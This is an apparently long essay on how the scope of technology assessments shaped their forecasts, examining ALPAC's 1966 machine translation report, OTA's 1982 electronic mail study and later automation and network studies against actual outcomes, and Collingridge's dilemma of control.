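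The committee forecast "no immediate or predictable prospect of useful machine translation". It added that nobody could rule out a sudden success, but thought one very unlikely. Victor Yngve, who led MIT's machine translation research, told the committee that fully automatic translation would one day be feasible, but that nobody could guess when.

The National Academy of Sciences report recommended that the government support computational linguistics, the study of language with computers, as a science, without expecting it to improve translation soon. It also recommended support for practical work to make translation faster, cheaper and better, including computer aids for human translators. A trial in Germany had impressed the committee. Translators without a computer-made glossary of a text's technical terms took 66% longer on average than those with one.

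### The uses that ALPAC left out

Hutchins (1996), a historian of machine translation, objects in *ALPAC* that the committee considered only how US government and military readers would use Russian documents. It ignored other languages and other possible users, especially businesses in an increasingly global economy. Hutchins thinks this reinforced an English-centred outlook that held back American research while work continued in Europe and Japan.

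Hutchins also criticises the committee for comparing the four systems' translations of ordinary scientific text with a 1954 demonstration built to handle a small set of chosen sentences, and for not mentioning that two of the four systems were still experimental. The committee put government spending on machine translation and related subjects at $20 million over ten years, but Hutchins thinks the true figure for American research on machine translation was nearer $12–13 million.

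Hutchins nevertheless defends much of the report. The translations were poor, and the committee was right to recommend computer aids and more basic research. Its forecast of no immediate success was also correct for the government readers it had studied. The agencies wanted advice about their own spending, and the committee reasonably questioned a research programme that had cost more than a year of government translation.

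By the committee's formula, machine translation saved about $13 per 1,000 words when a text had only one reader. The committee noticed this but set it aside because few government translations had so few readers. It left out translation outside government, where many texts, such as letters, shop instructions and messages from relatives, have only one foreign reader. Such a reader may be unable to afford a human translator, so the choice is often between a rough translation and none.

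This is the kind of use that spread. According to Hutchins, one of the four systems was probably an ancestor of SYSTRAN. In 1997 SYSTRAN supplied the translations for Babel Fish, a free website that became popular despite its many mistakes. In 2026 anyone with a phone can instantly translate a web page, a sign or a conversation, in more than a hundred languages, and general-purpose AI systems also translate well. Many professional translators now correct machine drafts, a method the committee had found slow and expensive. People still check translations where an error would be serious, as in contracts and medical instructions.

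### How the answers travelled

Harvey Brooks, who would later lead the 1969 panel on technology assessment, chaired the Academy committee that reviewed the ALPAC report. In a letter of 27 July 1966, printed at the front of the National Academy of Sciences report, he explained the reviewers' fear that the report, "read in isolation", might end support for computational linguistics as well as for short-term work on translation. Pierce had therefore written a statement on what computational linguistics needed, which Brooks quoted. It proposed that the government spend $2.5–3 million a year on research at four or five centres.

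The letter protected linguistics but not machine translation outside government. According to Hutchins, the report ended substantial US funding of machine translation research for some twenty years and convinced the public and many scientists that the technology was hopeless. For years, researchers were almost ashamed to admit an interest in it.

Hutchins also warns against exaggerating the report's effect. Georgetown University's project, which the committee criticised by name, received no funding after 1963, and Harvard's ended in 1964. Projects at Wayne State University and the University of Texas continued until 1972 and 1975. Some of the decline therefore began before the report, perhaps because the agencies were already losing patience.

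Both committees made claims broader than the use they had assessed. In 1940 the Navy set the narrow question, and the committee went beyond it with its remark about aeroplanes. In 1966 the committee narrowed its own question, then wrote that there was no useful machine translation and left out the qualification "for these readers". Other people took this as a judgment of the whole technology.

The Academies' present rule against going beyond the task would probably have removed the remark about aeroplanes. That would have spared the committee some embarrassment, but the Navy would still have learned nothing about jets. ALPAC's conclusions were all within its charge, so the rule would not have helped its readers. They needed a plain statement, next to the forecast, of which users and languages ALPAC had studied.

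## Drawing the boundary around one sector

ALPAC judged machine translation by the needs of one group of readers. Between 1976 and 1982, three public bodies instead limited their studies to one sector, each treating electronic mail as a problem for the US Postal Service.

The National Research Council's *Electronic Message Systems for the U.S. Postal Service* (1976) described possible systems and gave six pages to their impacts. *Implications of Electronic Mail for the Postal Service's Work Force* (1981), from the General Accounting Office (GAO, now the Government Accountability Office), estimated how many postal jobs would disappear. OTA's *Implications of Electronic Mail and Message Systems for the U.S. Postal Service* (1982) was the most detailed of the three. It is a good test case because it contains dozens of numbers tied to specific years, and the Postal Service publishes its mail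 volume every year.

### Three questions about the post

Congress had good reason to worry about the Postal Service. The law required it to break even and to deliver everywhere, and about 36% of its costs stayed the same however much mail it carried. If letters moved to computers, the remaining letters would have to cover those costs, so postage would rise and more customers would leave.

In January 1982 the Service had also started E-COM, which turned computer files from large businesses into paper letters. Telephone and computer companies objected to competition from a government agency, and the Justice Department went to court to stop it.

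House and Senate committees responsible for the post requested the study, and OTA addressed three questions:

1. How much mail would the Postal Service lose to private electronic mail and electronic payments?
2. Would the change in volume force it to change its postage, service or staffing?
3. What did electronic mail mean for the Service's future, and what part might the Service play in providing it?

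All three questions are about the Postal Service. OTA also discussed privacy and the computer and telecommunications industries, but gave them only "secondary emphasis". It referred readers to its broader 1981 report for the effects on society at large.

The study's advisers had interests well beyond its questions. They included Paul Baran, an inventor of packet switching, the method the internet uses to move data; Sherry Turkle, who studied how people relate to computers; and Alan Westin, a leading scholar of privacy.

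OTA divided electronic mail into three "generations", in a comparison that drew on the 1976 study:

- Generation I starts and ends on paper. The carrier scans a document, transmits it and prints it at the other end. The Postal Service's international facsimile service, INTELPOST, worked this way.
- Generation II starts on a computer and ends on paper. The carrier prints the message near its destination, and a postal worker delivers it. E-COM was an example.
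- Generation III is electronic from sender to recipient, like today's e-mail.

This division suited a study of the post. OTA counted a message printed for delivery as mail because it still needed a letter carrier, and it counted an all-electronic message as one less letter for the post to deliver.

### How OTA projected the mail

In a five-step calculation, OTA started from the past growth of the mail and subtracted the letters it expected electronic systems to replace.

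1. Analysts took surveys of the mail in the late 1970s and sorted the 93 billion pieces sent in 1977 by content, sender and recipient.
2. They judged which kinds could move to electronic systems. Payments could replace bills, statements and cheques, which made up 28% of the mail. Electronic messages could replace letters and advertising, which made up another 39%.
3. They assumed that every kind of mail would grow by 2% a year if nothing replaced it.
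4. They subtracted the share that would move to electronic payments, and then the share that would move to electronic mail.
5. They added back the electronic messages that the Postal Service would deliver on paper.

The share of each kind of mail that moved in a given year followed an S-shaped curve, which rises slowly, then quickly, then slowly again:

f = P ÷ (1 + 19 × e<sup>−a(t − s)</sup>)

Here f is the share that has moved by year t, P is the largest share that could ever move, a is the early growth rate, and s is the year in which the technology reaches 5% of its possible market. OTA assumed that electronic payments could eventually replace 90% of household bills, would reach the 5% mark in 1985, and would at first grow by 20% a year. For 2000 the formula gives 0.9 ÷ (1 + 19 × e<sup>−3</sup>), or 46%. Businesses posted 8.9 billion bills to households in 1977. Growth of 2% a year would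 have made that 14 billion by 2000, so electronic payments alone would have removed about 6.5 billion.

The 2% figure already looked low. Mail had grown by about 2% a year since 1900, but by 4.2% a year from 1977 to 1981. The model put the 1981 volume at about 100 billion pieces, while the Postal Service expected to handle 110 billion. OTA corrected for this by raising all its results by 10%, but kept 2% as the growth rate for the next 20 years. It reasoned that mail typically grew by 1–2% a year in bad economic times and by 3% or more in good ones, and the economic outlook in 1982 was poor.

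In this main case, volume rose to 118 billion pieces in 1990 and fell to 89 billion in 2000. OTA then changed one assumption at a time, for example by raising growth to 3% or delaying all-electronic mail by three years. Across the nine versions, volume in 2000 ranged from 63 to 111 billion pieces. In the report's summary, OTA wrote that volume would probably peak within ten years and fall below the 1981 level of 110 billion in the 1990s, but that "under any plausible scenario" the Postal Service would still handle 70 to 110 billion pieces in 2000.

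To estimate staffing, the analysts treated 39% of postal work as fixed and 61% as depending on the amount of mail. Their published results fit the formula

L = 0.39 + 0.61 × V ÷ G

where L, V and G are the workforce, mail volume and productivity, each as a multiple of its 1980 level. In the main case, volume fell to 0.83 of its 1980 level and productivity rose to 1.35 times its 1980 level. The workforce therefore fell to 0.77 of its 1980 level of 667,000. OTA concluded that a cut of 20–25% was most likely. It warned that clerks and mail handlers would lose the most jobs, and that black employees might suffer disproportionately because many of them were mail handlers.

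OTA warned that its models' precision could mislead, that their results depended heavily on the starting assumptions, and that they described a "surprise-free" future. The models also left out the effect of postage rates on mail volume. OTA advised readers to look at general trends instead of specific numbers.

### What happened to the mail

The general trend was wrong, too. The Postal Service's own figures show that volume kept growing until 2006:

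| | OTA's forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Peak volume | Within ten years | 213 billion pieces in 2006 |
| Volume in 1990 | 118 billion (main case) | 166 billion |
| Volume in 2000 | 70–110 billion | 208 billion |
| Fall below 110 billion | In the 1990s | Still about 112 billion in 2024 |
| Workforce in 2000 | About 500,000–530,000 | About 788,000 permanent staff, or some 900,000 with temporary staff |
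| Electronic messages delivered on paper | 7–17 billion a year after about 20 years | E-COM closed in 1985 |

These forecasts concerned exactly what Congress had asked about, so their errors count against the study's accuracy within its scope. Some of its other forecasts did better. As OTA expected, mail stayed strong in the 1980s and all-electronic mail overtook the printed kind. First-class mail, which OTA thought the most vulnerable, eventually fell the furthest, but OTA's main case had it at 45 billion pieces in 2000, a level it reached only in about 2024.

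OTA's summary made forecasts, because it called a peak within ten years likely and gave a range for every plausible scenario. OTA wrote that the study was not intended to predict the future, and it could defend that statement by pointing out that the individual runs of the model are conditional.

OTA wrote that only growth 50–100% above the historical average, or a long delay in all-electronic mail and payments, could radically alter its projections. It thought neither was very likely. Mail volume actually grew by 3.4% a year from 1981 to 2000, 70% above the 2% that OTA assumed, even after subtracting any letters that electronic systems had replaced.

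The staffing calculation is more accurate when it uses the actual mail volume, which in 2000 was 1.96 times its 1980 level. With OTA's assumption about productivity, the formula then gives a workforce 28% larger than in 1980, or about 850,000 people, which is between the two official counts. The match may be partly luck, since productivity need not have grown as OTA assumed, but most of the error in the jobs forecast came from the mail forecast.

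GAO also expected the Postal Service to need far fewer workers. It averaged the results of four earlier studies to estimate that electronic systems would take 28 billion pieces of first-class mail in 2000, and the Postal Service put this figure into its own economic model. If private companies ran electronic mail without the Postal Service, it would need 463,000 full-time equivalents, down from 673,000 in 1979. Even with no growth in electronic communication, it would need only 585,000, mainly because GAO assumed that productivity would rise by 3% a year. GAO did not test how much its results depended on that assumption.

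### Did computers create mail?

Computers replace demand for the post when people use them to send letters they would otherwise have mailed, but they can also create demand. A company with a computerised mailing list can pick out likely customers, print a letter addressed to each by name, and sort the letters by postcode to earn a discount. A bank that keeps cheap electronic records can open more card accounts. If each account brings a monthly statement and a monthly cheque in reply, a million new accounts add 24 million pieces of mail a year.

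The Postmaster General raised this possibility in a letter of August 1980, complaining that GAO had "totally ignored" whether the new technologies would generate additional conventional mail. GAO replied that the four studies behind its estimate had covered both positive and negative effects on the mail.

OTA also expected electronic systems to stimulate new messages. In one version of its model, each electronic message that the Postal Service printed and delivered led to another of the same kind, which raised the projected volume for 2000 from 89 to 102 billion. OTA called this assumption speculative, and it never tested whether computers would increase the number of ordinary letters.

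There are signs that they did. Third-class mail, which was mostly advertising, tripled from about 30 billion pieces in 1980 to about 90 billion in 2000 (by then under a new name). It accounted for some 60 billion of the 100 billion pieces added to the mail overall. Population growth cannot explain this, since total mail rose from 480 pieces per person to about 740. Customers were also sorting more mail themselves, a job well suited to computers, even before OTA reported. According to GAO, they sorted 2.2 billion pieces of first-class mail in 1977 and an estimated 7.5 billion in 1980.

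The figures do not prove that computers caused the growth. Businesses also posted more because sorting discounts made it cheaper, and because the economy grew by a little over 3% a year, about as fast as the mail. Still, mail had not always kept up with the economy. OTA cited a study showing that Americans sent 76 million first-class letters for each billion dollars of disposable income in 1951, but only 57 million in 1977. Cheap computing is a plausible reason the decline then stopped.

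Slow adoption explains much of the rest of the error. OTA expected that in 1987 all-electronic mail would start replacing letters from businesses and government to households, and that it would grow by 40% a year at first. Under its formula, electronic mail would have replaced 90% of those letters by 2000, but only about 42% of American households had internet access that year.

OTA's main case projected that the Postal Service would lose 45% of its mail to all-electronic systems and payments by 2000. The Service delivered 208 billion pieces that year, so a 45% loss would mean people would otherwise have mailed 376 billion. Mail volume would have had to grow nearly 7% a year to reach that total, so the true loss must have been much smaller.

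Slow adoption of electronic systems does not fully explain the forecast's error. Even if they had replaced no letters, growth of 2% a year would have produced 160 billion pieces in 2000, and growth of 3% would have produced 193 billion. The actual figure was higher than both. OTA therefore underestimated how many letters people and businesses would want to send, in addition to overestimating how quickly electronic systems would replace them.

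Letters and cards between households made up less than 8% of the mail in 1977, while businesses and other organisations sent more than 80%, so e-mail between friends and relatives could do little to reduce the total. The volume of mail depended more on when companies would stop posting things to people's homes, and for 20 years computers made it easier for them to post more.

### What e-mail did outside the post

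The study's coverage is harder to judge than its accuracy. These are some of the effects that electronic mail has had on people and organisations other than the Postal Service:

| Effect | OTA's 1982 study |
|---|---|
| Outsiders can intercept messages or trace who writes to whom | Named |
| People without electronic access lose out when older services shrink | Named |
| Advertisers send unwanted messages to millions at almost no cost | Not named |
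| Criminals use false messages to steal passwords and money | Not named |
| Employees answer work messages in the evening and on holiday | Not named |
| Colleagues in different countries work together every day | Not named |
| An e-mail address becomes the key to a person's other accounts | Not named |

OTA deserves credit for raising the first two problems, privacy and access. It explained that electronic systems could easily produce extensive records of who wrote to whom, that most transmissions were unencrypted, and that it was unclear how far the laws protecting letters applied to electronic messages. These points were mainly about E-COM, but they apply just as well to e-mail. OTA also noted that a shrinking Postal Service might cut deliveries to people who had no good electronic alternative.

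GAO came close to naming the effect on working hours. It noted that employees away from the office could check an electronic mailbox by telephone or portable terminal, but it saw only the advantage of faster replies.

The list was written with OTA's study at hand, so a percentage would mean little, but it does show a pattern. OTA named effects that involved the Postal Service's duties, such as keeping letters private or serving remote areas, but not the effects on offices, crime or daily life. It made clear that it was excluding some topics by pointing to the broader 1981 report, and the two studies together covered more than either did alone.

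OTA overlooked an important development within the postal sector. It correctly judged that merchandise could not be sent electronically, and it expected electronic catalogues to replace some printed advertising. But it did not consider that people who ordered from those catalogues would need their purchases delivered. At the time, the Postal Service seemed to be losing its parcel business. GAO reported that its share of the market had fallen from 800 million packages in 1970 to 200 million in 1979. In 2020, during a boom in online shopping, the Postal Service delivered more than 7 billion packages.

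### Effects that travel between sectors

An indirect effect comes about through another effect, often in a different sector. Joseph Coates, an American specialist in technology assessment who worked at OTA in the 1970s, illustrated the idea with a chain of consequences of television:

1. People have a new source of entertainment at home.
2. They stay in more, and go out less to clubs and bars where they would meet others.
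3. People in the same community meet less often and depend less on each other for entertainment.
4. Neighbours become strangers and find it harder to deal with shared problems.
5. Family members depend more on each other to meet their emotional needs.
6. Some couples cannot meet these heavier demands, and more of them divorce.

A study for broadcasters might stop at the first step, while one for bar owners would cover the second. Officials in charge of family law would not think to commission a study of television sets.

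Coates's chain also shows why a panel might reasonably stop early, since each step is less certain than the one before it. If each of the last five steps had an 80% chance of following from the one before, the chance of reaching the sixth would be about one in three. A forecaster who follows every chain to its end will describe many things that never happen. The chain is more useful for finding questions to investigate than for making forecasts.

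The growth of the mail can also be described as a chain running from the computer industry through banking to the post. Cheaper computers let banks manage more card accounts, the accounts produced more statements and offers, and postal workers had more to deliver. OTA's model included banking, using results from its own study of electronic payments, but only as something that would remove bills and cheques from the post. Any letters that banking added could be counted only as part of the assumed 2% growth rate.

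Commissioning a study of every sector would not solve this problem, because each study would probably treat the other sectors as fixed. The number of possible connections also grows much faster than the number of sectors, and ten sectors have 90 one-way connections between them. Some of these connections form loops. For example, online shopping gave the post more parcels, and cheap, reliable delivery then made online shopping more attractive.

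These connections matter most for what economists call a general-purpose technology, one used across most sectors that prompts further inventions in them. Electricity is the standard example, and computing is another. A new letter-sorting machine mostly affects the post, so a postal study can cover nearly all its effects. Computers changed banks, shops, advertisers and the post at the same time, and the changes in each affected what the others needed.

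The narrow question gave OTA a manageable set of data and a client that could act on the answer, and it produced numbers definite enough for later readers to check. A study of everything computers might do to society could have been too vague to test. A sector study can also follow connections to other industries, as OTA did with payments, if researchers look for effects that run in both directions.

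Even a complete set of sector studies cannot include a sector that does not exist yet. In 1982 no congressional committee oversaw web-based e-mail, spam filtering or online retail, and no companies in those fields existed to request a study.

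## Choosing how far ahead to look

A sector that does not yet exist may emerge within the period a panel studies or only after it. A panel that looks five years ahead will miss slow effects, however well it understands the technology. Looking 20 years ahead lets a panel consider them, but it must then make assumptions about prices, laws and rival technologies that may not hold for that long.

Scoring forecasts for accuracy favours short horizons. A forecast of "little change" is correct if little has changed by the last year of the study, even if a great deal changes the year after. Short-horizon forecasts do worse on coverage, because judges who list the important effects two decades later will include many that the panel never had to consider.

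### Three panels that are all correct

Many technologies spread along an S-shaped curve, like the one OTA used for electronic mail. Suppose that the share of firms using some new office machine follows

share = 1 ÷ (1 + e<sup>−0.4(t − 15)</sup>)

where t is the number of years from now. Half of all firms use the machine by year 15, when its share is growing fastest, by about 10 percentage points a year. Suppose also that a firm with the machine needs 30% fewer clerks for the same work, and that the amount of clerical work grows by 1% a year. Three panels with perfect foresight up to their own horizons would report the following:

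| Horizon | Firms using the machine | Clerical jobs compared with today | What the panel would report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 2% | 5% more | A few firms are trying the machine, and clerical work is growing |
| 10 years | 12% | 7% more | The machine is catching on, but there are more clerks than ever before |
| 20 years | 88% | 10% fewer | Most firms use the machine, and clerical jobs are disappearing |

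The ten-year panel is nearly right that there are more clerks than ever, since the number peaks in about year 9. The number falls by 16% between years 10 and 20. A government that relied on either of the shorter studies would have had accurate advice but no warning of this fall. Extending the early trend would not have helped much, because a straight line through the first five years gives a share of 7% in year 20.

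The 20-year panel gives the warning only if it predicts the curve correctly. If the machine spreads five years later than expected, the share in year 20 is 50%, and there are 4% more clerks than today instead of 10% fewer. The panel would then have been wrong even about the direction of change. The same delay would barely affect the five-year panel's report, lowering its figure from 2% to 0.2%.

Small errors in growth rates also compound over time. OTA assumed that mail would grow 2% a year, but it grew 3.4%, a difference that produces a gap of 7% after five years and 31% after 20. The American defence work and Mullins's study reached different conclusions about how much accuracy falls as the horizon lengthens, so old forecasts do not settle the question.

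### Factories to the end of the 1980s

A 1981 workshop on robots led four congressional committees and subcommittees to request OTA's *Computerized Manufacturing Automation* (1984). It covered computer-controlled tools for designing products, making them and managing production. OTA concentrated on factories that make separate items, from bolts to aircraft, which left out industries such as chemicals.

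OTA forecast that the effect on national employment "will not be massive in the near term", meaning the rest of the 1980s. It expected factories to make only limited use of the technology in that time. Robots were well established only for spot welding, spray painting and some materials handling, and almost every fully linked system was a prototype. The technology was already good enough for most near-term uses, but OTA found that manufacturers had only begun to exploit it and adoption was still in its slow early stage.

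The near-term forecast was correct. American manufacturers employed about 18 million people in both 1984 and 1989. OTA was also right that factories without production workers would remain a remote possibility for at least 10 to 15 years.

For the long term, OTA called the potential effect on jobs "enormous" and urged the government, schools and industry to start planning. It expected demand to rise for engineers, technicians and mechanics, and to fall for labourers, clerks, drafters and machine operators, who alone made up 43% of the manufacturing workforce in 1980. OTA didn't say when these changes would happen or how large they would be, so the warning counts towards the study's coverage, but nobody could score its accuracy by the 30% rule.

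Manufacturing employment fell from about 17 million in 2000 to under 12 million in 2010, long after the 1980s. A reader who remembered only the near-term forecast would have been badly prepared for the decline.

The horizon explains only part of what the study missed. Economists disagree about how much of the fall in factory jobs came from automation and how much from imports, especially from China after it joined the World Trade Organization in 2001. OTA listed imports and exports among the influences on factory jobs and warned that foreign firms might benefit by automating faster. It did not estimate how much production might move abroad, because it was studying automation. A study of factory automation that looked ahead to 2010 would have had the same gap.

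In June 1984, two months after the automation study came out, the House Committee on Small Business asked OTA to add trade to a separate study of workers who had lost their jobs. OTA examined trade and technology together in that study and concluded that changes in the economy were displacing millions of workers.

### Offices to the year 2000

A year later OTA looked much further ahead, taking a 15-year view in *Automation of America's Offices, 1985-2000* (1985). The staff explained that they chose this period because Congress would care less about temporary difficulties than about lasting changes in the economy. Those changes would probably become visible only after most offices had computers and had learned to use them fully.

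The study used a model by Joseph Coates, who devised the chain of consequences of television, and Vary Coates, who directed the office study. The model has three stages:

1. In substitution, an organisation uses the new technology to do an old job, such as replacing a paper ledger with a computer.
2. In adaptation, it changes its procedures, jobs and lines of authority to suit the technology.
3. In transformation, it does things that were impossible before, such as tracking its stock continuously or selling data processing to other firms.

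Productivity can fall during substitution, because the office still runs on procedures designed for the old tools. OTA found many organisations at this stage in 1985, and many had hired more workers after buying computers. A study with a five-year horizon could easily have concluded that computers create office jobs.

OTA expected nearly every office to have a computer by the mid-1990s, with at least one terminal for every two or three workers. This was about right, or even a little cautious, since about half of all American workers, including those outside offices, used a computer at work by 1997. OTA also expected office workers to type less data into computers, because machines would exchange information directly, scan forms, or let customers enter their own details, as people already did at cash machines.

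The forecast for jobs was less accurate. OTA thought the number of office jobs would most likely grow more slowly and perhaps eventually fall, though it acknowledged that economic forecasting could not resolve the question. Clerical employment did grow slowly, from about 16 million in 1983 to about 19 million in 2000, or 14%, while total employment rose by about a third. But the number of executives, administrators and managers rose from about 11 million to 20 million. OTA had expected automation to reduce the number of supervisors and lower-level managers, although it said that growing demand for information might outweigh the savings in labour. The forecast was therefore right about clerks but too pessimistic about office jobs as a whole, and a different time horizon would not have corrected that error.

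The number of clerical jobs fell after 2000. On a broader official count, American office and administrative support jobs dropped from about 23 million in 2000 to fewer than 20 million in the early 2020s. Mass working from home began in 2020. OTA had given a chapter each to home-based office work and to sending data entry to countries with lower wages, so both count as effects it covered, even though they grew much larger after the last year of its forecast.

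The public internet did arrive within the 15 years. OTA expected networking to be a major trend, and it described how a hospital's computer might bill an insurer's computer, which would send a payment order to a bank's computer. But it did not list a public network that any office or household could join among the dominant trends. This was probably because OTA was following the equipment that vendors sold to offices, while the internet was still a tool for researchers. The network engineer Bradner (2000) recalled that even in 1988 the internet was a limited network linking educational, research and government sites.

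### Networks to the year 2000

By 1994 the internet was hard to ignore for anyone studying communications. That October, a federal working group asked the National Research Council to find out what networks companies expected to build over the next five to seven years. A steering committee of 12 experts wrote the resulting report, *The Unpredictable Certainty* (1996), after a workshop, a public forum and a call for papers from industry and researchers.

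The committee warned that no available data could support precise forecasts of what companies would install by particular dates. In the National Research Council's chapter on deployment, it gave broad expectations instead:

| Expectation for the next five to seven years | Outcome in about 2000 |
|---|---|
| Ordinary voice calls remain the main telephone service | Correct |
| Household modems run not far above 28.8 kilobits per second | The fastest reached about 56 |
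| ISDN, a digital telephone line running at 128 kilobits per second, is available almost everywhere, but sales depend on its price | Few households bought it |
| Optical fibre reaches only business customers in dense districts | Largely correct |
| Mobile data runs at 10–20 kilobits per second | Correct |
| Cable television lines carry data at hundreds of kilobits per second or more | Correct, though only about 4% of households had broadband of any kind |

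This was a good record. The short horizon suited the subject because companies take years to replace cables and switches, and the committee had asked them about their plans. The committee also avoided guessing how many ISDN lines companies would sell, saying instead that rapid growth was possible only if the price came close to that of an ordinary telephone line.

Several of these correct answers stopped being true soon afterwards. The number of American telephone lines peaked in about 2000 and then fell, and by 2022 more than 70% of adults lived in homes with mobile phones but no landline. Fibre reached homes slowly. Broadband Communities' *Fiber Trends* put the number of homes passed by fibre at 50.6 million in 2020.

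In 1996 the National Research Council noted that no telephone company had announced a large-scale deployment of DSL, which sends fast data over ordinary copper telephone lines. By the end of 2000 there were about two million DSL lines, and the National Academies' *Broadband* (2002) described telephone and cable companies as still upgrading their networks. DSL went on to serve some 30 million American lines before customers moved to cable and fibre. According to the Fiber Broadband Association's *Fiber for Breakfast Week 24* (2026), it now makes up a tiny fraction of broadband equipment shipments. A panel could have accurately described the networks of 2000 and 2026 without giving DSL much space in either description.

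The committee expected the internet to evolve into the future infrastructure rather than be replaced, and Bradner (1996) agreed in *Certainly Unpredictable*, a review of its report. The National Research Council's *Public Policy and Private Action*, the report's chapter on government, said that attention to the internet had grown during the project as more people experimented with it.

The committee openly left out most of the internet's effect on society. The National Research Council said the project tried to hold other issues constant while it studied technology and business models. It excluded legal barriers to competition, universal access and the "democratization of cyberspace", but added that a complete assessment would have to consider them to some degree. Some people involved already saw that these issues mattered. Vice President Al Gore wrote to the committee that he wanted a network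 on which individuals could produce information as well as consume it. *The Internet—A Model* (Glatzer 1997), which a retired executive of the online service Prodigy wrote for the project, predicted "a stunning social change".

Some of that change came within the years the committee studied. Napster, which let millions of people copy music from one another for free, started in 1999. Social networks with hundreds of millions of members came later, and their effects were not of the kinds the committee studied, so looking further ahead would not have been enough to include them.

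### Collingridge's dilemma

Panels often choose a short horizon because distant effects are hard to foresee. But if they wait until the effects are plain, it may be too late to do much about them. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described this problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). To avoid a harmful effect, people must know about it and must still be able to change the technology. Collingridge thought that they could rarely do both. Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, sets out the reasoning as a formal argument, which runs roughly as follows:

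1. People try to control a technology either early, by predicting its effects, or late, by reacting to them.
2. Early predictions are too unreliable to justify changing the technology.
3. By the time the effects are clear, the technology is so entrenched that changing it is costly and slow.
4. Therefore attempts to control a technology fail, whether people act early or late.

Collingridge's example, like the 1969 panel's, was the car. In 1908 its design and use would have been easy to change, but nobody could have foreseen its effects. Now that the effects are obvious, the car is difficult to change. According to Collingridge, technologies become entrenched because they come to depend on one another, so changing one means changing many. Changing the car would also mean changing things like roads, filling stations and suburbs without shops.

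As a rough estimate, if replacing the hypothetical office machine costs every firm the same amount, a replacement programme would cost nearly 50 times as much in year 20 as in year 5, because 88% of firms would have the machine instead of 2%. A panel that reports early, when replacement is cheapest, also has the least reason to recommend it.

People can act at a point between very early and very late. Croy argues that many technologies, perhaps most, are at a stage where people can make somewhat reliable predictions. For the office machine, the years between 5 and 10 look promising. Up to 12% of firms use it by then, enough for researchers to study, and the rest have not yet committed themselves. This period is hard to recognise at the time. The same early figures could belong to a technology that never spreads any further, and the firms that buy first may not be typical.

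Early prediction is also easier when a technology resembles an older one. Croy points out that people could forecast the consequences of the electric car in 1990 much better than anyone could forecast those of the petrol car in 1908. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (2018), add that Collingridge's own work allows for this, since knowledge of similar past decisions can help people avoid big mistakes before they know much about the new technology. OTA's 1984 study partly supports the objection. From early uses of factory automation, OTA worked out which kinds of job would shrink, but not when or by how much.

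Governments sometimes remove a harmful part of a technology after it is entrenched. Fuel companies began adding lead to petrol in 1923. The United States began phasing it out in the 1970s and banned it for road vehicles in 1996. Between the late 1970s and about 1990, the average amount of lead in Americans' blood fell by more than three-quarters, and people kept their cars. But the phase-out started half a century after companies began adding lead, and generations of children breathed it in the meantime. Late control can therefore work, but the delay supports Collingridge's point that it is slow.

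How entrenched a technology becomes depends partly on how people build it. Collingridge therefore recommended choices whose mistakes people can discover quickly and fix cheaply. Genus and Stirling give the example of a system of many small units, which leaves more options open than one that depends on a few very large ones.

Croy objects that this flexibility costs money, and that nobody can tell early on how much of it is worth paying for. In 1908 no one could have estimated the cost of monitoring air pollution from cars, let alone the cost of the pollution itself. If prediction is as hopeless as Collingridge claimed, there is no way to know whether future mistakes will be serious enough to justify the expense. Croy advises, more modestly, that at least some of the alternatives under development should be easy to correct.

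## Whether narrow scope caused the misses

The use, the sector and the years that a panel studies all limit what it can foresee. But an effect can lie outside those limits and still have escaped the panel for some other reason. To blame the scope, a critic has to establish three things:

1. The panel missed an important effect.
2. People could have foreseen the effect at the time.
3. A panel with a wider charge would have considered the effect and judged it correctly.

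Narrow scope caused a miss only if all three conditions hold. If nobody could have foreseen the effect, a wider charge would not have helped. If a wide panel would also have overlooked or dismissed it, the cause lies in the members' assumptions or in how panels work.

Almost everything that happens was predicted by someone, so a critic can nearly always find one person who foresaw what a committee missed. A fairer test is whether a well-informed panel would have had good evidence for the prediction when it wrote its report.

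### What others knew about electronic mail

OTA's 1982 study of electronic mail left out most of the technology's effects outside the Postal Service, including unwanted advertising and daily teamwork between distant colleagues. The sociologist Starr Roxanne Hiltz and the computer scientist Murray Turoff had foreseen some of these effects in their 1978 book *The Network Nation*. The book is about computerised conferencing, in which people type messages into a shared discussion stored on a computer, where others can read and answer them whenever they like. Online forums and workplace chat use the same idea.

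According to *The Network Nation Revisited*, Hiltz and Turoff predicted that conferencing would be prominent in most organisations by the mid-1980s and as widely used as the telephone by the mid-1990s, and that home use would reduce television viewing. They also expected people with shared interests to form groups online and much of the workforce to work from home at least half the week.

Their dates were much too early. The prediction for the mid-1990s fails even with the leeway of the 30% rule, because most American households still had no internet access in 2000, while more than nine in ten had a telephone in 1978. The book would score poorly on accuracy, but it named effects that the mail study omitted.

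Hiltz and Turoff also had evidence from systems already in use. During the 1970s the federal government used a conferencing system that Turoff had designed. *Meeting through your computer* (Turoff and Hiltz, 1977) describes how 30 to 100 officials at a time met through it to decide how wage and price controls applied to particular cases. A federal agency later used it to follow a truckers' strike in 1974 and a chlorine shortage in 1975. The Institute for the Future, a Californian research organisation, ran a similar system called FORUM. *The FORUM project* (1976) covers 28 experiments in which about 150 scientists conferred over the ARPA network, the forerunner of the internet, from terminals in their offices or at home.

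OTA had access to this knowledge. The mail study's advisory panel included Roy Amara, the institute's president, and Jacques Vallee, who had worked on FORUM. Robert Johansen, another institute researcher, was a contractor on the study.

People had noticed unwanted messages too. In 1975 the network engineer Jon Postel pointed out that computers on the ARPA network could not refuse messages selectively. In 1978 a computer salesman sent an advertisement to several hundred of the network's users. In March 1982, five months before the mail study came out, Peter Denning, the president of the Association for Computing Machinery, wrote to its members about "electronic junk". A former president of the association sat on OTA's panel.

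Some of the study's other omissions were harder to foresee. An e-mail address became the key to a person's other accounts only once people had accounts with dozens of websites, and there were no websites in 1982.

### Two OTA studies with the same advisers

If the scope of the mail study caused these omissions, a wider study by the same people should have avoided them. OTA nearly carried out such a study. In 1978 it began a single assessment of national information systems, with parts on electronic mail, electronic payments, criminal records and the effects common to all such systems. But staff and advisers decided that they could fully assess policy effects only for a particular system in its own legal and economic setting, so each part became a separate study.

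The general part appeared as OTA's *Computer-Based National Information Systems* (1981). It had the same 30 advisers and project director, Fred Wood, as the mail study, so the two studies' different assignments probably explain much of the difference in what they covered.

The general study went far beyond the post. OTA warned that:

- organisations would increasingly collect information about people without their knowledge;
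- computer predictions might deny people credit, insurance or jobs, and might discriminate against groups that had suffered discrimination before;
- automated benefit systems might handle normal claims quickly but reject unusual ones;
- print publishers might lose out to competitors with better technology;
- television tailored to each home would change the role of the broadcast networks;
- people without the money or skill to use information services would fall further behind.

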